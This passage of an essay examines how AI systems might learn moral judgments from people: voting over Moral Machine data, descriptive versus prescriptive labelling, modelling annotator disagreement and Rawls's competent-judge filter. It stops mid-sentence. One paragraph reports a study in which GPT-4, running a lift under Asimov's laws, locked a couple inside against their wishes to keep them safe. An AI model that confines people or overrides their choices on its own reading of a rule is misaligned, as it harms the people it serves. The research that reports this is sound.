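Constructivists tie moral truth to reasoning more than to feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), they hold that no moral facts exist independently of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. The theory appeals partly because it promises objective truths that don't depend on our actual judgments. Thomas Scanlon, for example, counts an act as wrong if it would be forbidden by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Survey answers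 can't replace this test, because people may reject a principle unreasonably or accept it in ignorance.

Sharon Street's constructivism stays closer to people's actual judgments. On her 2008 definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a person has a reason to do something when the judgment that they have that reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued suffering would have reason to torture people, so her theory gives no ground for calling consistent cruelty a mistake. But someone who says wealth should not affect who gets a kidney and then favours rich patients has probably made a judgment that would not survive scrutiny. On Street's view, truth is also relative to each person's standpoint, so a label that pools many people's verdicts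 need not be true from anyone's standpoint.

Conventionalists, who base moral claims on the actual agreements and practices of a group, could accept unrefined verdicts more readily. They would still need verdicts that represent the group, and they would have to say that reformers who oppose an accepted practice are mistaken until the group comes to agree with them.

### Who gets to decide

A law can be unwise and still bind the citizens who voted against it. Much of the appeal of following public opinion comes from this idea, which doesn't require the public to be right.

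Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from the fact that ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without settling them. They argue that machines can make ethical decisions anyway by combining people's opinions. Their system uses about 18 million choices that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine website, each between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash. It works in these steps:

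1. Describe each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many people of each kind would die, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally.
2. Estimate from each voter's choices a list of weights, which shows how much each number matters to that voter.
3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, use the average weights to score the available outcomes and choose the highest.

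Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under their model of voters, all common voting rules would accept the outcome chosen in step 4 as a winner. They also compared the averaged weights with a vote among a sample of the individual models. The two picked the same outcome in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging therefore loses little of what the voters' models contain, but these results don't measure whether the voters choose well.

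The political case for such a system doesn't depend on the trolley-style dilemmas. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* points out that members of hospital ethics committees often have different values from the community around them. The public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented, and it may stop supporting a hospital that ignores them. A philosopher would need some authority to override the public's priorities for kidney patients, and being right about ethics may not provide it.

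This is a strong argument about who should decide, but it doesn't show that the decision will be correct. Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's decisions only "credible". They would use the vote only after technical ways of avoiding the crash and all legal constraints had failed to settle the matter, and they hope to add ethical principles later, with the vote as a fallback. They concede that Moral Machine users may be poorly informed or hurried. They expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out, but errors that users share would not.

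They also describe a project with better-informed voters, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff involved in distributing donated food in Pittsburgh. Many compared as many as 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. A system like this has a better claim to represent the people it affects than one trained on the judgments of website visitors.

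Averaging may also fail to represent the public fairly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse a population of two groups whose members agree with one another. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between the arrows, divided by 180°, is the share of dilemmas on which the groups disagree. The averaged arrow lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The smaller its angle to the minority's arrow, the more of the disputed dilemmas are decided the minority's way.

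A minority of 30% wins less than 30% of its disputes with the majority, and its share falls as the two groups disagree more often. It wins about 26% if they disagree on half of all dilemmas and about 13% if they disagree on five in six.

These figures assume that people report their preferences honestly. When each group reports whatever weights serve it best, Feffer and colleagues find that a stable outcome does not always exist, and that when one does, the majority wins every dispute. A car could instead follow one voter drawn at random. This would give the minority its 30% on average and remove any reason to lie, but Feffer and colleagues think it has serious shortcomings. They want people who disagree to deliberate together, in a way that gives disadvantaged groups an effective voice.

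### Getting an "ought" from a survey

Kim and colleagues object to learning ethics from observation at all, because they hold that no valid argument leads from purely descriptive premises to a moral conclusion. For example, "few people are honest" doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical. Similarly, "most judges called this act acceptable" doesn't imply that it is acceptable.

Adding a premise such as "machines ought to reflect observed human values" would make the argument valid. Kim and colleagues reject this premise because observed human behaviour includes regular small-scale cheating and, in some societies, slavery. If developers leave such behaviour out of the training data, they rely on their own principles and should state and justify them.

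The objection has little force against someone who uses a predictor only to describe what people think, a use Kim and colleagues accept. Other defenders can supply the missing premise. Response-dependent theories connect moral truth to people's responses, though usually to idealized ones. The political defence rests on the moral claim that a machine acting for a public ought to follow the public's judgment, so it doesn't derive an "ought" from survey data alone.

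Another, more general reply is that every moral theory starts from judgments. The philosopher W. D. Ross called the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people "the data of ethics" and compared them to sense perceptions in science. Scanlon similarly holds that reasoning about what we have reason to do needs substantive judgments as inputs. Kim and colleagues seem to rely on such judgments too. They reject the premise about observed values because it would have machines imitate cheating and slavery, an argument that persuades only people who already judge those things wrong.

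I think the reply shows that moral judgments are evidence, but not that the most common judgment is true. A straight stick looks bent in water to nearly everyone, and physicists treat that appearance as data but explain it with a theory on which the stick is straight. Ross's comparison therefore supports using moral judgments as a starting point that other judgments and reasons can correct. A model that only predicts people's judgments doesn't make those corrections.

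### Errors by people's own standards

In 1972 the US Supreme Court justice Thurgood Marshall argued that Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it well, and would find it shocking and unjust if they were better informed. The Duke and Guelph researchers cite a 1976 study by Sarat and Vidmar as confirming this hypothesis. They conclude that researchers can estimate what the public would believe under better conditions, not just what it believes now, although they expect that basing policy on such estimates would be controversial.

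Suppose Marshall was right and most people had labelled the death penalty "acceptable". A predictor trained on those labels would have learned a verdict that many of those people would have withdrawn after learning more. Calling that verdict an error doesn't put a philosopher's opinion above the public's.

Most defenders of human judgment as a target can agree that people's better-informed judgments are a better target than their initial ones. Jiang and colleagues already try to correct shared prejudices. A response-dependent theorist or a constructivist can say that the better-informed verdict is closer to the one that matters. Someone who wants machines to follow the public can still prefer the judgment that the public would stand by. The exception is someone who thinks that whatever most people say in a survey is correct, who would have to say that a majority that changed its mind was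 right both before and after.

The argument from error therefore requires only that judges would take back some of their verdicts by standards they already accept. Researchers can look for such verdicts by giving judges more information and asking them again. If few verdicts change, a predictor of ordinary verdicts is close to the target these defenders have in mind.

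## What annotators are asked, and what counts as a correct label

People can label the same cases differently if researchers ask them a different question. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), researchers randomly assigned people to five versions of a task labelling hate speech and offensive language. The share of posts labelled hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on each set of labels.

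Using a language model as the judge doesn't avoid this. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) points out that a model may give the same labels each time it repeats a task but different labels when researchers present the task in another, equally defensible way.

A verdict predictor therefore learns to answer the question its judges answered, which may not be the one its developers intended.

### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

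*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should choose between two kinds of labelling. In descriptive labelling, researchers ask judges for their own opinions and keep the disagreements. In prescriptive labelling, judges apply a written standard, and researchers treat disagreement as a sign that someone misapplied the standard or that it was unclear.

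Descriptive labels work like a very detailed survey, so they suit a researcher who wants to know what different people believe or to predict how acceptable users would find something. Prescriptive labels suit someone who needs consistent behaviour, such as a social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind better in general, but they object to datasets whose creators never chose between them, because the labels then neither record the range of opinion nor apply one standard consistently. They also think that reducing a survey of opinions to one majority label, as Jin and colleagues did with the cannonball case, defeats the survey's purpose.

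To illustrate the difference, Röttger and colleagues asked 60 crowdworkers in the UK to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They picked posts that had split an earlier set of three judges two to one. Each of three groups of 20 had different instructions:

- The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and were told to ignore what other people might think.
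- The second group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines, and were told to ignore their own feelings.
- The third group answered the second group's question with only a one-sentence definition of hate speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement between judges | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
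| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' κ is a measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The first group agreed 73.9% of the time, but its κ of 0.20 implies that C was about 67%. Judges would agree that often if they assigned the labels at random and used one about four times as often as the other.

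Annotators in the third group agreed with each other no more than those in the first, although they were asked about criteria instead of feelings. Röttger and colleagues take this to mean that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. A dataset can therefore look prescriptive but still record annotators' opinions.

The high agreement in the second group shows that its members understood the guidelines in much the same way, but not that the guidelines were right about which posts are hateful.

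### Judging a violation and recording its features

Some rules forbid anything that has certain features. To find out whether an item breaks such a rule, researchers can ask judges directly, or ask them which of those features it has and then apply the rule themselves. Logically, the two methods should agree. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using four invented rules based on real ones.

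| Setting | Items | Features the rule forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Photos of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meal | Photos of food | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Pet | Photos of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comment | Comments from online forums | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender and similar traits; threats; obscene language |

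Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 crowdworkers labelled each item under each method. One group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Another group marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a judge as finding a violation if they marked at least one feature. Balagopalan and colleagues call the second group's labels "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use that word differently, so "feature-based" is clearer here.

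The feature-based method produced more violation labels in all four settings. On average, the share of judges whose answers amounted to "violation" was up to 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and pets. The labels differed significantly on 3.5% of the individual comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63% of the meals on which the feature-based judges were divided.

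A gap of this size can reverse a majority label. Suppose 12 of 20 judges think a breakfast has a lot of sugar, but only 8 of 20 say it breaks the school's meal rule. The feature-based label is then "violation" and the direct label is "no violation".

Some of the gap could arise because a judge who answers three yes/no questions has three chances to say yes. But the feature-based group also marked 11 of the 12 individual features more often, so this can't be the whole explanation. Context doesn't explain the gap either, because a significant gap remained in a third version where the researchers told judges what the features were for, such as deciding whether the clothes would suit an office or school.

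Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people who judge whether a rule was violated give the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly finding that a skirt violates a rule may harm the person wearing it, so that mistake can matter more than wrongly describing the skirt as short.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on held-out items, using the direct labels as the standard. The models trained on feature-based labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where the judges had found none. The average drop in accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small model to direct labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on the feature-based labels improved it by 2.1%.

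These results depend on taking the direct labels as correct, which is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce human judgments about violations. But under the rule, a dog with any listed feature is unsuitable, so a landlord could argue that the lenient judges misapplied it. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which method is the right way to judge. They also picked items in which a forbidden feature was arguably present, so a random sample of meals or dogs might show a smaller gap.

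### Four questions about one case

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) uses dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. In one example, someone's brother has got into graduate school and asked for help with the cost. The person can afford it but has two children, and wants to know whether it is okay not to pay. One commenter thinks family comes first, and another thinks a parent owes more to their children than to a brother.

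Researchers who show this case to 100 judges could ask any of the four questions in the table below. For the third, they need a rule, such as "adults must help pay for a close relative's education if they can do so without hardship to their children". For the fourth, they list the features this rule depends on: whether the relative asked, whether the person can afford it, and whether paying would cause the children hardship.

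| Question | What a perfect predictor would learn | What would make a label an error |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this wrong?" | How many of the judges think that refusing is wrong | The judge misread the case or gave an answer that isn't their own view |
| "Would most people call this wrong?" | What the judges believe about other people's views | Most people in the relevant population would answer differently |
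| "Does this break the rule below?" | How the judges apply this rule | The answer conflicts with the rule as its writer meant it |
| "Which of these features are present?" | Which facts the judges find in the description | The judge marked an absent feature or missed a present one |

If 60 judges answer the first question with "wrong" and 40 with "acceptable", both groups have done the task correctly. Some of the 60 may still have made a moral error, for example if they would change their minds after thinking about what the children need. The labels don't show this, because the judges were asked only what they thought.

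Annotators need some instructions about what counts as a moral verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes a study in which judges were told to take each scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances, and set aside etiquette and, in most cases, the law. So Delphi's verdict that throwing a meatball is rude would probably not belong in that dataset. The study compared models with the judges' majority label but did not treat this label as moral truth.

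The second question asks for a fact about a population, which a survey could check. A judge who sees nothing wrong with refusing can correctly answer "yes". All 100 judges could also be mistaken. If each assumed that other people put family first, every label would be "yes", even if most of the public thought refusing was fine. A model that predicted these labels perfectly would then have learned the judges' shared misconception about public opinion.

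On the third question, a judge's own view of family duty isn't supposed to matter. Judges can still disagree about what counts as hardship, or about whether to follow the rule's wording or its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models, in line with human intuition, consider both the wording and the purpose when they judge violations. If the writer of the rule says that ordinary saving for a child's education doesn't count as hardship, researchers can correct every label that assumed it did. But a predictor could learn to apply a cruel rule just as accurately.

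The answers to the fourth question contain no verdict, so the researchers calculate one from them with a formula. The formula gives "wrong" if the brother asked, the person can afford it, and the children would not suffer. Judging by the results for meals and pets, these verdicts may well be harsher than the ones the same judges would give directly.

### What a written standard fixes

Prescriptive labelling has the advantage of defining what counts as an error. Under a guideline that a patient's wealth must not affect who gets a kidney, a label that favours a patient for being rich is a mistake even if most annotators would have chosen it, and a reviewer can find and correct it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline each label rests on, which would make such mistakes easier to trace.

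Anyone can also read a written standard and challenge the view it contains, which Röttger and colleagues count as one of its main advantages. A crowd's shared assumptions are harder to challenge because nobody has written them down.

However, a written standard can also be mistaken. Suppose researchers had told annotators, when smoking in offices was normal, to label an act acceptable if it was legal and customary. The annotators would have agreed almost unanimously that lighting a cigarette in a crowded office was acceptable. If one had worried about the smoke and answered "wrong", a reviewer would have changed her label to "acceptable".

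Good guidelines reduce random error, and they can remove some of the judges' shared errors. But any error in the guidelines becomes a new shared error, because every careful judge repeats it. Prescriptive labelling replaces the judges' opinions with those of the people who wrote the guidelines. This is an improvement if the writers know better than the judges, though people may still dispute the writers' right to decide.

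A standard can't settle every case either. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a tired person who asks a chatbot for medical advice. One judge may prefer the most accurate answer, another the one that refers the person to a doctor, and a third the one that causes the least anxiety. All three principles are sensible, so the judge has to decide which comes first. In two datasets where people had compared chatbot answers, Buyl and colleagues found that judges had a great deal of freedom to make such decisions and often used it arbitrarily. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) similarly argues that broad principles such as "avoid harm" don't specify how to weigh them against other principles in borderline cases.

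A reading of a rule can stray far from what its author probably intended. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe.

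He et al. tested two remedies from the legal system: rewriting ambiguous rules and telling interpreters how to read them. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, both remedies made a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent. Clearer rules do not remove every bias, though. Röttger et al. cite work on hate speech labels in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias but did not eliminate it.

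### Modelling disagreement

Much recent research no longer assumes that each case has one correct label, partly because annotators often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes real differences in judgment from annotation errors, which are labels given for invalid reasons, such as misunderstood instructions. It cites an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. Judges disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of these disagreements were purely due to error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes a case study in which disagreement came largely from stable differences between judges, such as how strict they were.

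Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, review more than 110 works on disagreement. The oldest approach, from 1979, keeps the idea of a single correct label but treats it as hidden. A model estimates how reliable each judge is and gives more weight to the better ones. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and says "wrong", while two judges who are each right 60% of the time say "acceptable". If both labels are equally likely beforehand and the judges err independently, the odds that the act is wrong are

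(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.144 / 0.036 = 4.

The hidden label is therefore "wrong" with a probability of 80%, although most of the judges said otherwise.

This can correct for careless judges, but it helps little with errors that judges share. Without an answer key, the model estimates the judges' reliability from patterns of agreement among their answers. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) assumes that judges identify the right category more often than not. That assumption is false for the omission cases in the 1,000-case example. With many judges per case, such a model would treat the majority's verdicts as correct and, like the benchmark, rate the flawless judge below an ordinary one.

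Skorski and Landowska used this method to study which moral values a text expresses, such as care or loyalty, not whether an act is wrong. On average, human judges missed 52.7% of the moral content identified by the inferred labels, while three language models missed 19.4%. The models raised slightly more false alarms. An independent expert reviewed selected posts in which a model had found much more moral content than the judges had, and judged the model correct in most cases. In some of these posts, no judge had found any moral content, so it took someone outside the group to notice it.

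A second approach predicts each judge's labels separately. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained judges had labelled for moral values. It gave a language model a small extra layer for each judge, to learn how that person's labels tend to differ from others'. The model's score for predicting individual labels rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100. If the disagreements had been purely random, knowing who gave a label would not have helped. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) combines the two approaches, using judges' backgrounds to filter out careless labels while keeping systematic disagreements between groups.

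Other researchers train models on the whole spread of labels for each case. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested this on detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on the spread matched the judges better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they treated more comments as contested than the judges did. They were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency method at identifying which comments people would disagree about.

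Russo and colleagues measured a similar problem in general-purpose models on 1,618 of the Reddit dilemmas. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who called the behaviour acceptable with how often a model did when asked repeatedly. The gap was small when people agreed, but averaged about 34 percentage points for OpenAI's models when people were evenly split, often because a model kept giving the same answer. The models they tested are now well behind the best available.

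The researchers then prompted models with samples of the values people tend to cite on each topic. This cut the average gap over all the dilemmas to 8 points, from 22 with the best earlier method. On 300 new dilemmas, the gap fell from 24 points to 11.

Keeping disagreement also means choosing which differences to keep. Xu and Jurgens argue that pooling judges into a consensus is a moral choice as well as a technical one, because it can erase minority views. But modelling people by demographic group can produce stereotypes, and some disagreement comes only from confusion or fatigue. They cite a study in which people labelling text gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time.

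*Distributions In, Distributions Out* goes further than most of this work by arguing that, where people are genuinely uncertain, the spread of their labels is the ground truth. This makes sense if the aim is to predict what people think. It is harder to accept as a claim about what is right, because a model can't learn from the proportions whether the larger group is mistaken, as it may be in the vaccine case.

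## Training only on considered judgments of competent judges

A developer who keeps the full range of people's verdicts preserves their disagreements but still can't tell which side is mistaken. The developer could instead choose people who are well placed to judge, have them judge in good conditions, and discard the verdicts that still look unreliable.

The idea goes back to *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, where Rawls (1951) looked for a reasonable method of settling conflicts between people's interests. He compared the task to inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports a conclusion. He proposed to look for moral principles in the verdicts of people who are likely to judge well, much as logicians can look for rules of evidence in the judgments people already make in science and daily life.

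### Competent judges and considered judgments

A competent judge, for Rawls, has four characteristics:

- **Intelligence:** normal intelligence is enough, because he assumes that brilliant people have no monopoly on moral insight.
- **Knowledge:** the judge knows what one can reasonably expect an average intelligent person to know about the world, and also knows the facts of the case.
- **Reasonableness:** the judge follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to reconsider, and tries to allow for their own biases.
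- **Sympathy:** the judge understands the interests in conflict, from experience or by imagination, and considers each as carefully as if it were their own.

Even a competent judge can have a bad day, so Rawls counts a verdict as a considered judgment only if it meets seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for the verdict, for example by being punished.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it personally.
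3. The case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult. Hypothetical cases don't count.
4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side.
5. The judge feels certain.
6. The verdict is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have given the same verdict on similar cases.
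7. The judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Rawls sets these criteria without saying which verdicts are correct. He wanted to support moral principles by showing that they fit the verdicts of competent judges. If "competent" meant "accepts these principles", the fit would be guaranteed and would prove nothing. The seventh condition avoids the same circularity by excluding verdicts derived from principles, which can't be used to test those principles. For judges, he chose characteristics that help people find things out in any subject, and he regarded defining competence by race or class as a mark of ideology.

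The next step is to look for principles that would produce the same verdicts when any competent person applied them. Rawls called such a set an explication and required that an ordinary competent person be able to understand it.

### The Delphi team's version

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale implementation of Rawls's proposal. They say Rawls imagined presenting many moral scenarios to "various people" and looking for patterns that reveal their underlying values. This describes a survey and leaves out the selection of judges and verdicts, which takes up much of Rawls's paper.

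Few of the Norm Bank's verdicts would pass that selection. Many of the situations were invented. Some came from real people's posts, but the crowdworkers usually read only a short description, and they could not look into the facts or hear from the other people involved.

Rawls also wanted principles that people could read, criticize and apply, whereas Delphi stores what it learned in its parameters. He distinguished his inquiry from a psychological study of moral judgments, and Delphi is closer to such a study. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the competence of judges in studies like theirs. They reply that such studies have shown bottom-up methods to be reliable for describing patterns of human moral judgment. Rawls, however, wanted to know which principles are justified.

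### A filter for training labels

A developer who wanted to follow Rawls more closely could collect training data like this:

1. Choose judges by testing their general knowledge, open-mindedness and understanding of other people's interests, without asking about their moral views.
2. Give each judge real cases in which they have no stake.
3. Provide the facts, statements from everyone involved, and plenty of time.
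4. Record the verdict, how sure the judge is, and whether they worked it out from a principle.
5. Put similar cases to judges in other places, and to the same judge some weeks later.
6. Discard verdicts that a judge was unsure of or derived from a principle, and those that did not recur.
7. Train the model on what is left.

Considered judgments from competent judges would cost far more than crowdworkers' labels, so a dataset would contain fewer labels. That may be acceptable, since Delphi came close to its full accuracy with only a tiny part of its training data.

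The filter would remove many ordinary mistakes. It would exclude the kidney surgeon's 3 a.m. verdict because he had no time to read the charts, and a landlord's verdict on a dispute with his own tenant because he stands to gain. A verdict that depended on the judge's mood would probably fail when the judge saw a similar case on another day.

Mistakes that competent judges share are harder to remove. Suppose five judges independently consider 1,000 cases, and the developer keeps a case only if all five agree. On 900 of the cases, each judge has a 95% chance of being right. On the other 100, judges tend to make the same mistake, and each has only a 20% chance of being right.

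| Labels used | Cases kept | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict on every case | 1,000 | about 95 | 9.5% |
| Unanimous verdicts only | about 729 | about 33 | 4.5% |

The judges often disagree on the 100 difficult cases, so the filter removes most of them and halves the share of wrong labels. But nearly all of the remaining 33 or so have the wrong label. Without the filter, about six of the 100 would have had the right label by luck, so the filtered data contains even less evidence against the common mistake.

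Filtering for unanimity helps least when nearly all judges make the same mistake. If each judge had only a 5% chance of being right on the 100 difficult cases, the judges would be unanimous on about 77% of them, as often as on the other 900, so about 10% of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

Rawls's demand for agreement across times and places helps exclude local prejudices. A verdict that rests on prejudice against Roma people might be stable among judges in one region, but judges elsewhere might reject it in similar cases. However, nobody can consult future judges. Before researchers had established that cigarette smoke harms bystanders, a competent judge could have approved of smoking in a crowded office even after careful inquiry, because Rawls requires only the knowledge expected of an average intelligent person.

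Developers could also drop verdicts that psychologists trace to a morally irrelevant cause, but someone must first identify the cause and show that it is irrelevant.

### When a principle overrules a verdict

One part of Rawls's method can correct shared errors. After finding principles that fit most considered judgments, he compares them with the judgments that don't fit. Sometimes people decide on reflection that the judgment was wrong and the principle right. In his example, competent people often blame others for characteristics they could not have changed even if they had wanted to. When someone points out that this conflicts with a rule against such blame, they frequently withdraw the judgment. Rawls would like to find an explanation for the mistake, such as a false belief or a narrow bias, but he does not require one.

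Jiang and colleagues date this idea to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and describe it as an amendment to his earlier proposal. But Rawls had already allowed principles to overrule judgments in his 1951 paper. His later method, reflective equilibrium, is more explicit that each can correct the other. People revise principles that conflict with judgments they can't give up, and give up judgments that conflict with principles they find more convincing, until the two fit together.

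Developers could show judges a principle that fits most of their verdicts and ask them to reconsider the ones that don't fit. Someone who objects to a vaccine that prevents more deaths than it causes might change her mind when she sees that she usually favours saving more lives. She might also keep her verdict and conclude that the principle needs an exception for causing death. Rawls would have her revise whichever seems mistaken on reflection, the verdict or the principle. Any shared error that survives this reflection will stay in the training labels.

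### Experiments on philosophers

Rawls does not require competent judges to have philosophical training, but a developer looking for better judges might well hire philosophers. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether irrelevant influences affect philosophers' verdicts less than other people's.

They used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the Switch case, a person can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, a person can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Many people approve of flipping the switch but not of pushing. Some philosophers explain this by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing their death as a foreseen side effect.

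Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order in which philosophers, other academics and people outside academia saw the cases. The order affected all three groups' judgments by a similar amount. About 54% of the philosophers rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad if they saw Switch first, and 73% if they saw Push first. Among the 91 philosophers with a doctorate and a competence or specialization in ethics, the figures were 50% and 75%.

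The order of the cases also influenced which principles philosophers accepted. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing Switch first, but only 46% after seeing Push first. When the order of another pair of cases also varied, the figures were 70% and 28%. Schwitzgebel suggests that some philosophers chose a principle afterwards to justify verdicts that the order had influenced. That would be a problem for reflective equilibrium too, because principles chosen this way can't correct the verdicts.

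Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering.

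The order effects remained. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), participants rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average if they saw that case first and 4.2 if they saw it second. Philosophers were about as susceptible to order as the other participants. Among philosophy professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally if they saw Switch first and 56% if they saw it second.

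The experiment also tested framing, the effect of describing the same facts in different words. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants instead read that 600 people would die under the first programme. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when they were described in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

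Reflection changed the verdicts but not these effects. Participants told to reflect took about twice as long over the trolley cases, and 39% of them rated the two cases equally, compared with 54% of the rest. The order of the cases affected their verdicts just as much. Philosophers who said they knew the problems well, had expertise in them or already had a stable opinion were no less susceptible than their colleagues.

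The 2012 finding that the order of cases affected philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect did not recur. Support was 59% when they saw Switch first and 62% when they saw the other case first, which is not a detectable difference. So the evidence that order influences verdicts on cases is much stronger than the evidence that it influences support for principles.

Some of the framing effect may have a sensible explanation. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss a proposal that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make different choices reasonable. They reply that this should have produced the same pattern when participants saw a second case, but the effect shrank in that case. They allow that some other explanation might make the answers rational.

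In a later preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five known biases. Overall, the biases influenced both groups, and the philosophers' small apparent advantage was not statistically significant. Of the five biases, framing a choice in terms of lives saved or lost influenced philosophers most clearly.

Philosophers did better on a case in which someone can make a noise to lure a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement depended on whether the question mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, but the wording had no detectable effect on philosophers. Wiegmann noted that this finding would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests. The study found no sign that philosophers judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves,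 a bias that earlier research had reported in them.

### Fleeting reactions and considered judgments

Rini, later a co-author of the Delphi paper, argues in *How not to test for philosophical expertise* that the early experiments did not test considered judgments. Most philosophers already know the trolley cases, and someone who has taught a case for years should report their usual answer whatever order the cases come in. If the order changed the answer, the philosopher probably had no settled view, and an unstable reaction is not a considered judgment by Rawls's definition. Rini also notes that only a minority shifted. The 2012 study estimated that order influenced the endorsement of the doctrine of double effect for 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethicists.

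This is a good reply on Rawls's behalf, since his stability condition is meant to exclude such verdicts. But it depends on people being able to tell which of their judgments are considered, a difficulty Rini acknowledges. In the 2015 experiment, 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion on these cases, yet their verdicts were no steadier than the others'. Asking people whether their opinions are stable may be a crude measure of stability, but a developer who relied on judges' own reports would have accepted these verdicts.

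The experiments therefore give developers more reason to avoid relying on credentials or confidence than to abandon the filter. Developers could show each case to several groups of judges, varying the order of the cases and their wording, and discard a case if the verdicts differed. This would probably remove the Switch case, but it would not catch a bias that affected every version of a case in the same way.

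Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the ordinary methods of normative ethics against sceptics who draw on these studies. The dispute is partly about whether thought experiments are a good source of moral knowledge. Rawls's 1951 conditions would have excluded trolley cases because they are hypothetical, though Rini notes that he later dropped the requirement that cases be real. These experiments don't show how stable philosophers' verdicts are on the everyday disputes Rawls had in mind.

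### Predicting better judgments

Collecting considered judgments for every case would be slow and expensive. A developer could instead measure how people's verdicts on some cases change in better conditions, and use this to predict the verdicts they would give in those conditions on the rest.

The team behind *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes to do this for kidney transplants. Their standard comes from ideal observer theory, a tradition in moral philosophy on which, roughly, we are justified in believing that an act is wrong if and only if an informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of it. They would estimate such an observer's verdicts by changing what participants see:

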